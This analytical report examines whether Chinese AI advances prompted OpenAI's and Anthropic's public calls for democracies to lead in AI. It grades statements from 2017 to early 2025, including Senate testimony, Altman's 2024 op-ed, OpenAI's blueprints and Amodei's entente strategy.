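# Chinese AI progress and the timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls for a democratic lead

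## The question and what each answer predicts

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Both argue publicly that the United States, or democracies together, must stay ahead of authoritarian states, chiefly China, in AI. This report calls that argument democratic-lead rhetoric. Meanwhile, Chinese developers have released steadily stronger models. Did the two companies adopt the argument because Chinese models had improved, or were they already making it and only later cited the models as support? If Chinese progress persuaded them, the argument should soften when that progress stalls. If it rests on something else, such as a view about authoritarian government, Chinese models' test scores will have little effect on it.

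### Early restraint and the later argument

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its founding post (OpenAI, 2015) stated an aim to benefit "humanity as a whole" and promised to collaborate freely with other institutions. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the post the same day, including a line that AI should be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's current page omits the word "safely", which shows that dating a company's views requires copies made at the time.

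OpenAI's charter, which Euronews (2026) dates to 2018, went further by pledging that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A typical trigger for the pledge would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The pledge set no condition about the other project's country, and the charter mentions neither China nor democracies. Euronews reported that OpenAI left the pledge out of the new principles it published in April 2026.

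Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI with colleagues to start the company. The host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* called it a "mission-first public benefit corporation", a company with a legal duty to a public purpose as well as to its owners. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the fullest early statement of its thinking, Anthropic argued that some dangers might appear only in systems near human level, so safety researchers needed frontier models to study. It admitted that such work could speed up the technology it worried about, and said it had at first kept its model Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. It also feared that competitive races could lead "corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems", a concern that applied to any competitor.

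The later argument is that democracies must lead in AI. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reports that Altman, in a July 2024 op-ed, described a choice between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, with "no third option". By May 2026 Anthropic was writing that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Anthropic kept its earlier worry alongside the new one. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei used a single essay in September 2026 to urge a global slowdown, say that slowing down would require cooperation with China, and warn that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger".

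### Two meanings of "democratic"

Before Altman's op-ed, OpenAI had used the word "democratic" in a different sense. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set the rules that AI systems follow. It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and reach a decision transparently. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants. The questions included how an AI assistant should talk about public figures, and OpenAI wrote that no single person, company "or even country" should dictate the answers. The program drew nearly 1,000 applicants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

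By July 2024, Altman was using "democratic" to describe a group of states opposed to authoritarian governments. "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here," he said in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). In 2023 the contrast had been with decisions a company makes behind closed doors. An American-led coalition could win even if the public had almost no say in how the winning systems behaved, and a worldwide public deliberation would not require any side to win.

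The older sense of "democratic" is still in use. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) asks that key decisions about AI be made "via democratic processes" and not left to AI labs, and he does not mention China. What follows concerns only the second sense, democratic states ahead of authoritarian ones. Anyone who dated OpenAI's turn to that sense by searching its output for the word alone would wrongly choose 2023.

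### Chips, weights and copied answers

Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips. Anthropic regards this computing power, which the industry calls "compute", as the critical bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials have tightened these export controls in rounds. For example, Nvidia's H800 chip was legal to sell to China under the first rules but illegal from October 2023, as Amodei recounted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025.

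A model is "open-weight" when its developer publishes its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone can then download, modify and run it. OpenAI mostly sells access to closed models, though it released two open-weight ones in August 2025. Outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves, so its release leaves unusually good public evidence of what its developer could do at that date. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out as an open-weight model in the summer of 2026, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described both its frontier-level performance and its open weights as shocks to the American debate.

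Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train an ordinary model on huge amounts of text, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, until the model produces useful chains of intermediate steps. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Amodei argued at the time that companies were still spending so little on reinforcement learning that modest sums produced large gains, and that several companies could therefore match one another for a while. If he was right, the gap between American and Chinese models looked narrower then than it would later.

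In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. US security agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese developers had aggressively distilled Claude and OpenAI's GPT models; China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and the technique common, as ABC News reported. A Chinese model that gained much of its skill from Claude has still closed a gap, but it is weaker evidence of what its developers could do alone.

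### A scale for grading statements

Companies mention democracy and American leadership in many tones of voice, so it helps to grade what they say.

1. **A passing mention of US leadership or democratic values.** In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that democracies "will play an essential role" in broadening access to opportunity. It named no rival for them to stay ahead of.
2. **An explicit claim that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian rivals.** Altman's remark about the democratic world needing to win is one.
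3. **A policy program built on that claim.** Altman's op-ed qualifies. He asked for stronger security against theft of model weights, far more data centers and power plants, clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, and new international bodies for AI. Anthropic's May 2026 paper, which urged Washington to defend the American lead in compute, qualifies too.

A policy request reaches step 3 only if the company justifies it by the need to stay ahead. OpenAI's 2024 op-ed justified its request for AI infrastructure by the contest with authoritarian states, which meets this condition. The 2026 agenda also asked for AI infrastructure, but justified it by local and national economic growth, so that request does not count.

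The date of "the shift" depends on which step counts as the shift. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described Altman's argument in 2024 as "not new" but his policy prescriptions as more detailed than before. On that reading, OpenAI reached step 2 some time before July 2024 and step 3 around that month, so two people could agree about the documents and still date the company's shift differently.

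### Three accounts

On the driver account, new evidence of Chinese progress caused the labs to adopt the argument for a democratic lead or sharply strengthen it. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, published a hostile version of this account in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a response to the May paper.

On the reinforcement account, the labs already believed the argument and cited Chinese progress afterwards. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, comes close to this view in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, where he compares Anthropic's beliefs about China to religious dogma, marked by an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence. If contrary evidence cannot change a belief, the belief probably did not depend on favorable evidence. But Ding is a critic, and people can be stubborn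 about well-founded beliefs too.

The other-cause account attributes the calls to politics, funding, or the expected nearness of very powerful AI. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* points to commercial interest on both sides, since Altman benefits if the world wants American models and Anthropic benefits if it values caution. On nearness, Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes* reported in January 2026 on an essay in which Amodei thought world-transforming AI might be two years away and wanted democracies to outpace autocracies. Someone with those views will call for a democratic lead more insistently each year even if Chinese models don't improve.

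The accounts lead to different expectations about the record.

| | Order in time | Mention of Chinese models | Relation to the measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Step 2 or 3 statements begin, or sharply intensify, after notable Chinese advances | Statements at the turning point cite particular models or results | Rhetoric rises as the gap narrows and eases as it widens |
| Reinforcement | Step 2 or 3 statements come before those advances | Early statements cite none; later ones do, with much the same argument and requests | Rhetoric stays fairly steady while the examples change |
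| Other-cause | Statements follow elections, funding needs or shorter forecasts | Mentions are incidental | Rhetoric follows the other cause, whatever the gap does |

The middle column is easy to misread because some statements fit both the driver account and the reinforcement account. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. Both accounts predict such a statement, so telling them apart requires knowing what the company was asking for before the evidence arrived. Amodei's January 2025 essay is more useful because he included that information. He had argued for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier, and he thought DeepSeek's releases made them "even more existentially important". Deciding whether his insistence strengthened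 sharply after the releases requires comparing the earlier and later texts.

The last column also has a problem. In May 2026 Anthropic argued from American strength, saying that the democracies had a large lead in compute and should avoid squandering it. Two months later it argued from a shrinking gap. It wanted tougher measures both times. If a company can use either a wide gap or a narrow one to argue for the same measures, its rhetoric will not rise and fall with the gap, which fits the reinforcement account. But a company once alarmed by a Chinese model might stay alarmed after the gap widened again, so a failure to ease its rhetoric then is only weak evidence against the driver account. It would be stronger evidence if the rhetoric failed to rise when the gap closed.

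The correct account may differ between the two companies and between steps. For example, a lab might have reached step 2 for political reasons and step 3 because of a Chinese release.

### What dates can settle

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, so R1 could not have caused Altman's op-ed of July 2024. Weaker Chinese models released before then may still have influenced him, or he may have written it expecting something like R1. A fair test of whether Chinese progress drove the calls for a democratic lead therefore has to consider all the Chinese releases and how people judged them at the time.

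The inference in the other direction is much weaker, because an earlier event need not have caused a later one. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, point out that R1 arrived in January 2025, one week after the Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion Framework, an ambitious attempt to control the spread of AI around the world. They note that the mood in US policy swung within that week from extreme confidence to self-doubt. Donald Trump also took office on the day of R1's release. Anything the labs said in February came after all three events, so timing alone cannot show which of them mattered.

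The driver account also requires speakers to have had evidence of new Chinese capability, such as a model that matches an American one on a test. A government plan or a large budget is evidence of ambition. In the passages Ma quotes, Altman's op-ed mainly cites evidence of ambition: Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI would rule the world, China's plan to lead the field by 2030, and the willingness of authoritarian governments to spend heavily to catch up. None of those passages names a Chinese model. China had published its 2030 goal in 2017, so the goal by itself does little to explain why Altman wrote when he did.

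Finally, a model's release date can differ from the date when people noticed it. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024 to little public attention. The public took wide notice only in the last week of January, when DeepSeek reached the top of Apple's App Store and shook US markets, as NBC DFW reported; Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent. Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice a month earlier, adding "we certainly did". The relevant date for what Anthropic believed about Chinese capability is therefore around the turn of the year, but late January may matter more for what it chose to tell Washington, because policymakers were paying attention then.

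## What OpenAI said before DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's founders were discussing China as a threat by July 2017, seven and a half years before R1, but only in private. The evidence for that year is emails disclosed through a later lawsuit and officials' recollections that reporters published in 2026. These sources help show what the founders believed or were willing to tell officials. The three-step scale covers only public arguments, so the graded record begins in 2023.

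### Private remarks in 2017

The founders' first rival was Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this exchange among messages from the two men's court case and OpenAI's own posts. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder, that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

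On July 21, 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also a founder, a New York Times story about Beijing's plan for AI. Altman was not on the thread. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," Musk wrote, adding that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied that he agreed completely and set out a path for OpenAI: a research non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and after that a "Government project", for which he gave no date.

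Musk's fear of theft only makes sense if OpenAI had something worth stealing. His phrase "another reason" fits the rest of that month's correspondence. Eight days before Musk's email, Brockman told a colleague that he and Sutskever thought the non-profit form might no longer be right. On July 20, the day before the email, Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among OpenAI's coming tasks. The founders were already changing course because they lacked money and computers, and Beijing's plan was one more argument for doing so, which makes this a small example of the reinforcement account.

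The other claim about 2017 is more serious and harder to check. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Altman had told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He reportedly said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, Altman answered "I've heard things" when officials asked for evidence. He repeated the claim in several meetings and promised proof, but never supplied it. The officials investigated and found no sign of such a project, and one of them later called the story a "sales pitch". Kanchwala includes no reply from Altman.

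The account depends on what officials remembered about nine years later, and only one unnamed official called Altman's case a "sales pitch". Altman could also have been exaggerating a real plan, China's 2017 plan to lead the field by 2030. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes that plan as aspirational. But the sum fits a funding motive. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion, so a government grant in the billions could have paid for a good part of OpenAI's own plan. If Altman had made the same case in public, it would have reached step 3.

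Farrow and Marantz also reported that in OpenAI's early years, Brockman proposed that the company enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. OpenAI calls that description "ridiculous", but former employees stand by it, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. In an interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that the idea came to nothing and that OpenAI described it as one of many it had considered for a time. If executives did entertain it, they cannot yet have thought it vital to keep the technology out of Chinese hands. Marantz added in the same interview that the enemy in Altman's comparisons with the Manhattan Project was China when the subject was national security and Google when it was business.

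### The Senate testimony of May 2023

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he called it "essential" to develop AI "with democratic values in mind". He committed OpenAI to helping policymakers maintain US leadership "in key areas of AI" and looked forward to working with the White House so that the country "stays in the lead". He did not mention China or any other rival.

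He wanted the government to consider licensing or registering AI models above a certain level of capability, and to make developers test such models before release and publish the results. A broad group of experts would keep the standards up to date. None of these requests concerned a contest between states. He also said that "we are not alone in developing this technology", and took this as a reason for global licensing, possibly overseen by an intergovernmental body, whereas someone arguing for a democratic lead would take it as a reason to move faster.

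The passages on security were also about the company. Altman said that OpenAI kept the weights of its most powerful models within OpenAI and Microsoft, partly to protect its intellectual property, and that it guarded against theft by insiders. He did not connect these measures to who would lead the world in AI.

As Kanchwala relays the New Yorker's account, Altman stressed national competition to government officials and reserved international coordination for audiences worried about safety. Altman's testimony doesn't entirely fit that account, because he recommended regulation and international cooperation to senators. Either his views changed after the spring of 2023, or he came to think that Washington would respond to a different message.

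### Eleven weeks in 2024

A year later, on May 7, 2024, Altman spoke at a webinar held by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow there, asked how the government's treatment of AI as a strategic priority affected OpenAI's work. Altman described two conflicting aims. OpenAI was "very much clearly on the side of the US and our allies", but it also wanted the technology to benefit people who happened to live under governments it disagreed with. He said the company debated this all the time and had no answer. The trade-offs he mentioned were practical, such as where to build data centers and which countries should not have access to OpenAI's services (Brookings, *Shifting geopolitics in the age of AI*, transcript, 2024).

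Speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, Altman said he would like a coalition led by the United States, "but a fairly broadly inclusive one". He did not think it would work for only the United States to build AI data centers, and he would not feel good about that. He could imagine countries building their own while accepting common rules on the most catastrophic dangers, as they do for nuclear material. Asked about China, he expected disagreement on many important things but hoped that both sides wanted to reduce catastrophic risk, and he thought "we should try really hard" to reach an agreement on the highest-level safety issues. When Wirtschafter brought up a new method from Chinese researchers for releasing open models that are hard for others to retrain, Altman said he had not seen it and would look it up.

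This is still step 1, because Altman took a side and wanted it to influence how other countries built AI, but did not argue that it had to stay ahead.

On July 25, eleven weeks after the webinar, the Washington Post published Altman's op-ed *Who will control the future of AI?*, in which he no longer treated the two aims as conflicting. He argued that people everywhere would share in the benefits if the United States and its allies led, while an authoritarian state in the lead would keep the scientific, medical and educational gains to itself to cement its power. He said such a state would also force companies to hand over user data, and would use AI to spy on its own citizens and attack other countries with new cyberweapons. By presenting these as the only outcomes, with "no third option", Altman made democratic leadership the means of benefiting humanity, so a company with a humanitarian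 mission had no reason to hesitate between the two aims.

Altman's op-ed presented two futures as the only ones possible, but in May he had sketched another, in which many countries, perhaps including China, build data centers and all follow a short list of safety rules. The op-ed kept part of that idea. The last of its four proposals was for new international bodies to set norms for AI, which he wrote would require the United States "to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". He suggested several models, including an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an investment fund that governments could draw on if they committed to "democratic AI protocols", and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses. The fund would be linked to the AI safety institutes of countries such as Japan and Britain. The US government set up ICANN in 1998, and it later became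 independent. The op-ed therefore called for a lead with some cooperation, and its "no third option" line makes it seem harsher than it was when read alone.

His other three proposals dealt with security, infrastructure and what he called commercial diplomacy. He asked for "clarity" about how the United States meant to apply export controls, but did not ask for tighter ones. He wanted rules on which chips, training data and code could be housed in data centers abroad. He also wanted developers in friendly countries to have ready access to open-source models, which he thought would add to the American advantage.

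The full text confirms that Altman's evidence about rivals concerned only their ambitions. He named two American products, ChatGPT and Copilot, and no Chinese model, though he could have left out one that alarmed him to avoid advertising a competitor. The 2030 goal he cited came from the plan described in the news story that Musk had sent Brockman seven years earlier. His only judgment about relative capability was that the United States was ahead, which he credited to its political system for having "empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs and academics". If Chinese progress had driven his call for a democratic lead, one would expect some sign that the gap was closing, but he said only that continued American leadership was "far from guaranteed".

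Altman had made these requests before he justified them by the need for a democratic lead. At Brookings in May, he said that governments needed to speed up permits and help with supply chains so that companies could build much more computing capacity, and he described the energy to run the chips as "super hard" to secure. He argued then that abundant computing power would be cheap and therefore within everyone's reach. In July he asked for much the same construction so that democracies would keep their lead. Similarly, the 2023 testimony treated protecting model weights as a matter of company property, while the op-ed presented it as a way to ensure "that our coalition maintains the lead". This favors the explanation that something other than Chinese progress prompted the call for a democratic lead, because a company that needs power plants and data centers will look for the argument most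 likely to get them. The evidence is not conclusive, since computing power does help to decide who leads, and Altman may have come to see a second good reason for something he already wanted.

OpenAI was also moving closer to the national security world that summer. Ma noted that a few weeks before the op-ed, it had announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, would join its board's new safety and security committee. Wirtschafter mentioned at the webinar that OpenAI had also recently acted against five state-affiliated groups that were using ChatGPT for malicious purposes. Either development could make an executive think harder about authoritarian states, even if no Chinese model had improved.

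### Three documents between October and January

OpenAI published its next statement, *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security*, on October 24, 2024, the day the White House released a National Security Memorandum on AI. OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies "should continue to take the lead in AI development". This is a mild form of step 2, because OpenAI spoke of deterring "adversaries" without naming any.

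Most of the statement is about OpenAI's own work with the government. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on protecting critical networks, and with the US Agency for International Development on paperwork. It hoped to do more with the national laboratories. Because its policies forbade anyone to use its tools to harm people or develop weapons, OpenAI had to justify this work, and it did so by citing its belief that democracies should lead in AI. OpenAI was responding to the White House, which explains the timing without reference to any Chinese release.

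On November 13, eight days after the presidential election, OpenAI published an Infrastructure Blueprint for the US. This was the first time in this record that OpenAI publicly argued that China was gaining in some respect. OpenAI (2024) wrote that the United States led in AI innovation but that China "is building faster", citing its growing chip and energy production and its government-controlled data. The detailed evidence was about nuclear power. American reactors averaged more than 40 years old, and only a handful of new plants were under construction, compared with 23 in China. China had added as much nuclear capacity in ten years as the United States had added in forty.

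Such evidence shows more than ambition but less than AI capability. Reactors and chip factories are real achievements, and a country with plenty of both may train strong models later. But the number of reactors doesn't measure how good Chinese models were in November 2024, and OpenAI did not discuss those models. A supporter of the driver account could fairly count this document as partial support because OpenAI's argument cited Chinese progress of a kind, though it was progress in the same things OpenAI wanted the US government to help it obtain.

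OpenAI proposed five measures:

- special economic zones with faster permits for AI infrastructure
- a national program to build power lines, fiber-optic links and gas pipelines
- government commitments to buy energy, so that private investors would face less risk
- a North American compact for AI, which could grow into a bloc large enough to compete with China's infrastructure alliances
- use of the US Navy's experience with about 100 small reactors to revive civilian nuclear power

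It justified them partly by jobs and growth and partly by the need to protect the country and its allies "against a surging China", which is enough for step 3. OpenAI estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and wrote that the money would go to either American-backed or Chinese-backed projects. It repeated Altman's phrase from July, "no third option", but applied it to where investors would put their money rather than to two kinds of political system.

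OpenAI (2025) announced the last document, its Economic Blueprint, on January 13, 2025, a week before R1 and less than three weeks after DeepSeek released V3. The Blueprint, titled *AI in America* (2025), has the strongest language of the three. It describes AI as "too powerful a technology to be led and shaped by autocrats" and as a race that America "can and must win". It defines "democratic AI" as AI built on free competition and on freedom for developers and users, with limits that stop governments from using it to control their citizens or coerce other states. This definition has little in common with the broad public deliberation that OpenAI meant by a democratic process in 2023.

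Several of OpenAI's requests were new since November. It wanted the government to help American companies share frontier models with allies while limiting their export to "adversary nations" that might misuse them or appropriate the technology. It wanted companies that submitted to federal security testing to be exempt from state regulation of the same risks. It also wanted AI developers to be free to learn from publicly available information, and warned that developers in other countries ignored the rights of those who owned the material and would use it regardless. The exemption and the freedom to use public information would have been valuable to OpenAI whatever happened in China. Throughout the paper, OpenAI presents the Chinese Communist Party as the alternative source of money and technology if the United States fails to act.

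V3 came out between the two blueprints, so they allow a rough before-and-after comparison. OpenAI named neither V3 nor any other Chinese model in the January document, though it was an obvious place to show any alarm about V3. It came closest when it asked the government to share the results of its tests of "US and non-US AI models". Nearly all the infrastructure program carried over from November, including the economic zones, the transmission network, the federal financial support and the $175 billion. OpenAI's estimate of the American position also hadn't changed since the summer. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said "The U.S. has the lead right now" and added that the lead was "not guaranteed", according to Fox News' *OpenAI reveals AI policy proposals to best China*. Altman had written almost the same thing in July.

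The comparison has limits because OpenAI may have written most of the 15-page policy paper before V3 appeared. The tone grew sharper between November and January, and either V3 or the change of government could have contributed. *OpenAI urges US to prioritize AI funding, regulation* noted that Trump was to take office within days.

### Choosing a turning point

| Date | Statement | Step | What it cites about rivals |
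|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Written Senate testimony | 1 | Nothing |
| May 2024 | Webinar on geopolitics | 1 | Disagreements with China's government, and a hoped-for common interest in safety |
| July 2024 | Washington Post op-ed | 3 | China's 2030 goal, Putin's remark, authoritarian governments' spending |
| October 2024 | National security statement | 2 | Unnamed adversaries |
| November 2024 | Infrastructure Blueprint | 3 | The 2030 goal and Putin's remark, plus China's chips, energy and reactors |
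| January 2025 | Economic Blueprint | 3 | Investment that might go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party |

Altman's op-ed is the best candidate. It is the earliest public statement in the table at step 3, and in it he answered a question he had called open in May. OpenAI then treated the op-ed as company policy, quoting its central phrase in November.

GZERO Media did not find the argument new in July 2024, which suggests that it began earlier. The webinar partly supports this, because Altman already wanted an American-led coalition in May. But he had not yet said that the only alternative was an authoritarian future, and the argument for staying ahead depends on that claim. Counting private statements could move the date back to 2017, but in the six years that followed, OpenAI's public statements either left China out or, as in the 2023 testimony, recommended international rules.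 Its leaders held the idea in 2017, but that does not explain why they began using it in public only in 2024.

November is arguably the better date if a shift means a change in OpenAI's assessment of China rather than in its chief executive's rhetoric. The op-ed carried only Altman's name, and in May he had been careful to separate his own opinions from OpenAI's. November's Infrastructure Blueprint was the company's own document, and the first in which it claimed that China was moving faster at anything.

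The date chosen for OpenAI's turn matters most for the driver account. If OpenAI turned in July 2024, the only Chinese models that could have influenced it were those released by early summer 2024 or those its staff expected. If it turned in November, the Chinese progress it cited was in power stations and chip factories. DeepSeek-V3 could have played a part only if the turn came in January 2025, and by then OpenAI had been making the argument in public for more than five months.

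## What Anthropic said before DeepSeek-R1

Anthropic called for an American lead a year before OpenAI did. Amodei made the case to senators on July 25, 2023, and the Washington Post published Altman's op-ed on July 25, 2024. The argument was new for the company. In March 2023 Anthropic had published a long defense of its decision to build frontier models without mentioning any country by name.

### Frontier models without a rival

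Anthropic gave three reasons in *Core views on AI safety* for studying large models, besides the possibility that some dangers might appear only near human level. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, one copy of a model helps train another to follow written principles. Researchers also have to see how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only experiments on them could show it convincingly.

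All four are reasons for Anthropic to stay near the best existing models. They would apply equally if every frontier laboratory were American, so they give no reason to want one country ahead of another. Anthropic was wary of pushing the frontier forward. It generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, and it began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

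Anthropic came closest to discussing geopolitics when it forecast that rapid AI progress would change "power structures both within and between nations" and worried about competitive races. It treated both as dangers to everyone and did not propose that anyone win. Anthropic also said that if safety proved almost impossible to achieve, it might help direct collective effort toward safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". Someone who believed that democracies had to stay ahead would have asked what China would do during the halt. Anthropic did not ask this, so the post falls below step 1 of the scale.

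A company explaining why it builds something dangerous has good reason to use its best arguments. Either Anthropic's leaders gave little weight to a national lead in March 2023, or they preferred not to mention it.

### A lead that buys time for safety

Amodei testified to the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. That morning, Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) described Anthropic as known for deploying AI slowly and carefully. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he asked why anyone should develop AI if its risks were so severe. He gave the familiar answers that the benefits would be profound and that working at the frontier helps researchers find safeguards and warn of dangers. He also said that if the United States gave up AI, it would hand the technology's power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

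Amodei wanted the government to secure what he called the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines and chips to finished models, which thieves could "export" by hacking the company servers that held them. He said the United States had to do this "in order to maintain its lead" and to keep the technology from bad actors. Export controls on chips had been in force for nine months by then, and he asked for no specific new rule on them. He did ask the government to require companies like his own to meet stringent cybersecurity standards.

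Amodei's account of AI progress helps explain why chips mattered so much to a lead. He estimated a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of its algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly every year. Together, those rates increased a system's power about 6- to 20-fold a year. A country that could get neither more chips nor faster ones would gain only the doubling from algorithms, and would fall behind by a factor of about 3 to 10 in a year. Amodei did not make this comparison, and no embargo is that complete. But the comparison shows how someone could expect chip controls to preserve a lead without knowing how good Chinese models were.

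He argued just as firmly for restraint at home. He wanted new models to pass rigorous safety tests during development and before release, and suggested that Congress make the tests compulsory for all models. He wrote that there was a real possibility that such standards would cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

A country that slows down its own companies risks being overtaken, but Amodei argued that controlling the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". If rivals can't get the chips they need to catch up, American companies can take months to test their systems without losing the lead. On this argument, calling for both a lead and caution is consistent, though the argument doesn't guarantee that a government with a lead would use it for safety.

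The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, shows that Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the United States should restrict components made in China. Amodei replied that he did not know much about that issue and was more concerned about American technology ending up in the wrong places. Hawley then raised the possibility of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes many of the chips that AI developers depend on. Amodei agreed that the island was a "hot spot" and urged faster construction of chip factories in the United States. He thought they would take five to seven years, while some of the dangers he feared were two to three years away.

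Senator Richard Blumenthal later asked which countries came closest to the United States in AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named Britain. He had visited China's main AGI institutions a month earlier and thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He said the Chinese had mostly built "copycat systems", which were not nearly as good as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but that China's intention to lead was real. Amodei did not address this point.

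Amodei called for keeping the lead at a hearing where another witness, who had recently visited China, judged Chinese systems to be poor copies. This is hard to reconcile with the driver account, at least as an explanation of how Anthropic's argument began. Amodei may have been worried about future Chinese models, since he told the senators to make policy for where AI would be in two to three years, but he offered no evidence from China to support such a forecast.

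Amodei's testimony only just reaches step 3, and the grade is debatable. His prepared statement referred to the United States and never to democracies, and he told Hawley that a "state actor or criminal or rogue organization" might steal a model. But a criminal gang cannot take over a national lead, so his "adversaries" must include governments. He also justified securing the supply chain by the need to keep that lead, which meets the condition for step 3, though he justified the testing program on safety grounds.

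Some of the change since March was probably due to the audience. Senators are responsible for the national interest, and a witness who asks them to regulate American companies has to explain why this won't help other countries. Anthropic also kept its earlier explanation. In December 2023 its co-founder Jared Kaplan opened his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), also for the Senate, with the founding rationale from *Core views*, writing that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and could begin within a decade.

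### The entente strategy

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that powerful AI could do. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but saw no strong reason to think it would favor democracy or peace in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter issue *AI #86* (2024) quoted Amodei's explanation that human conflict is adversarial and AI can help both sides. Amodei was especially worried that AI would make propaganda and surveillance more effective, which he called "major tools in the autocrat's toolkit". He concluded that people who wanted AI to favor democracy and individual rights would have to fight for it.

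For the international side of that fight, Amodei proposed what he called an entente, a coalition of democracies. The plan runs as follows.

1. The coalition gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". It does so by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
2. It uses AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei called the stick.
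3. As the carrot, it offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
4. Its worst adversaries become so isolated that they do better to accept the same bargain and stop competing than to fight a stronger opponent.

Amodei thought that if all this worked, it could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. His was the most ambitious public program in either company's record before R1, and it clearly reaches step 3 of the scale.

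Amodei's argument for the plan is based on what any autocracy could do with powerful AI, so it does not depend on how good Chinese models were in 2024. In the passages that Mowshowitz and other critics quoted, he wrote about autocrats and adversaries in general and cited no Chinese model, laboratory or test result. He must have expected some Chinese progress, because nobody needs to delay a rival that could never catch up. But in July 2023 he had already called for keeping chips from adversaries, so he did not need evidence from 2024 for that part of the plan.

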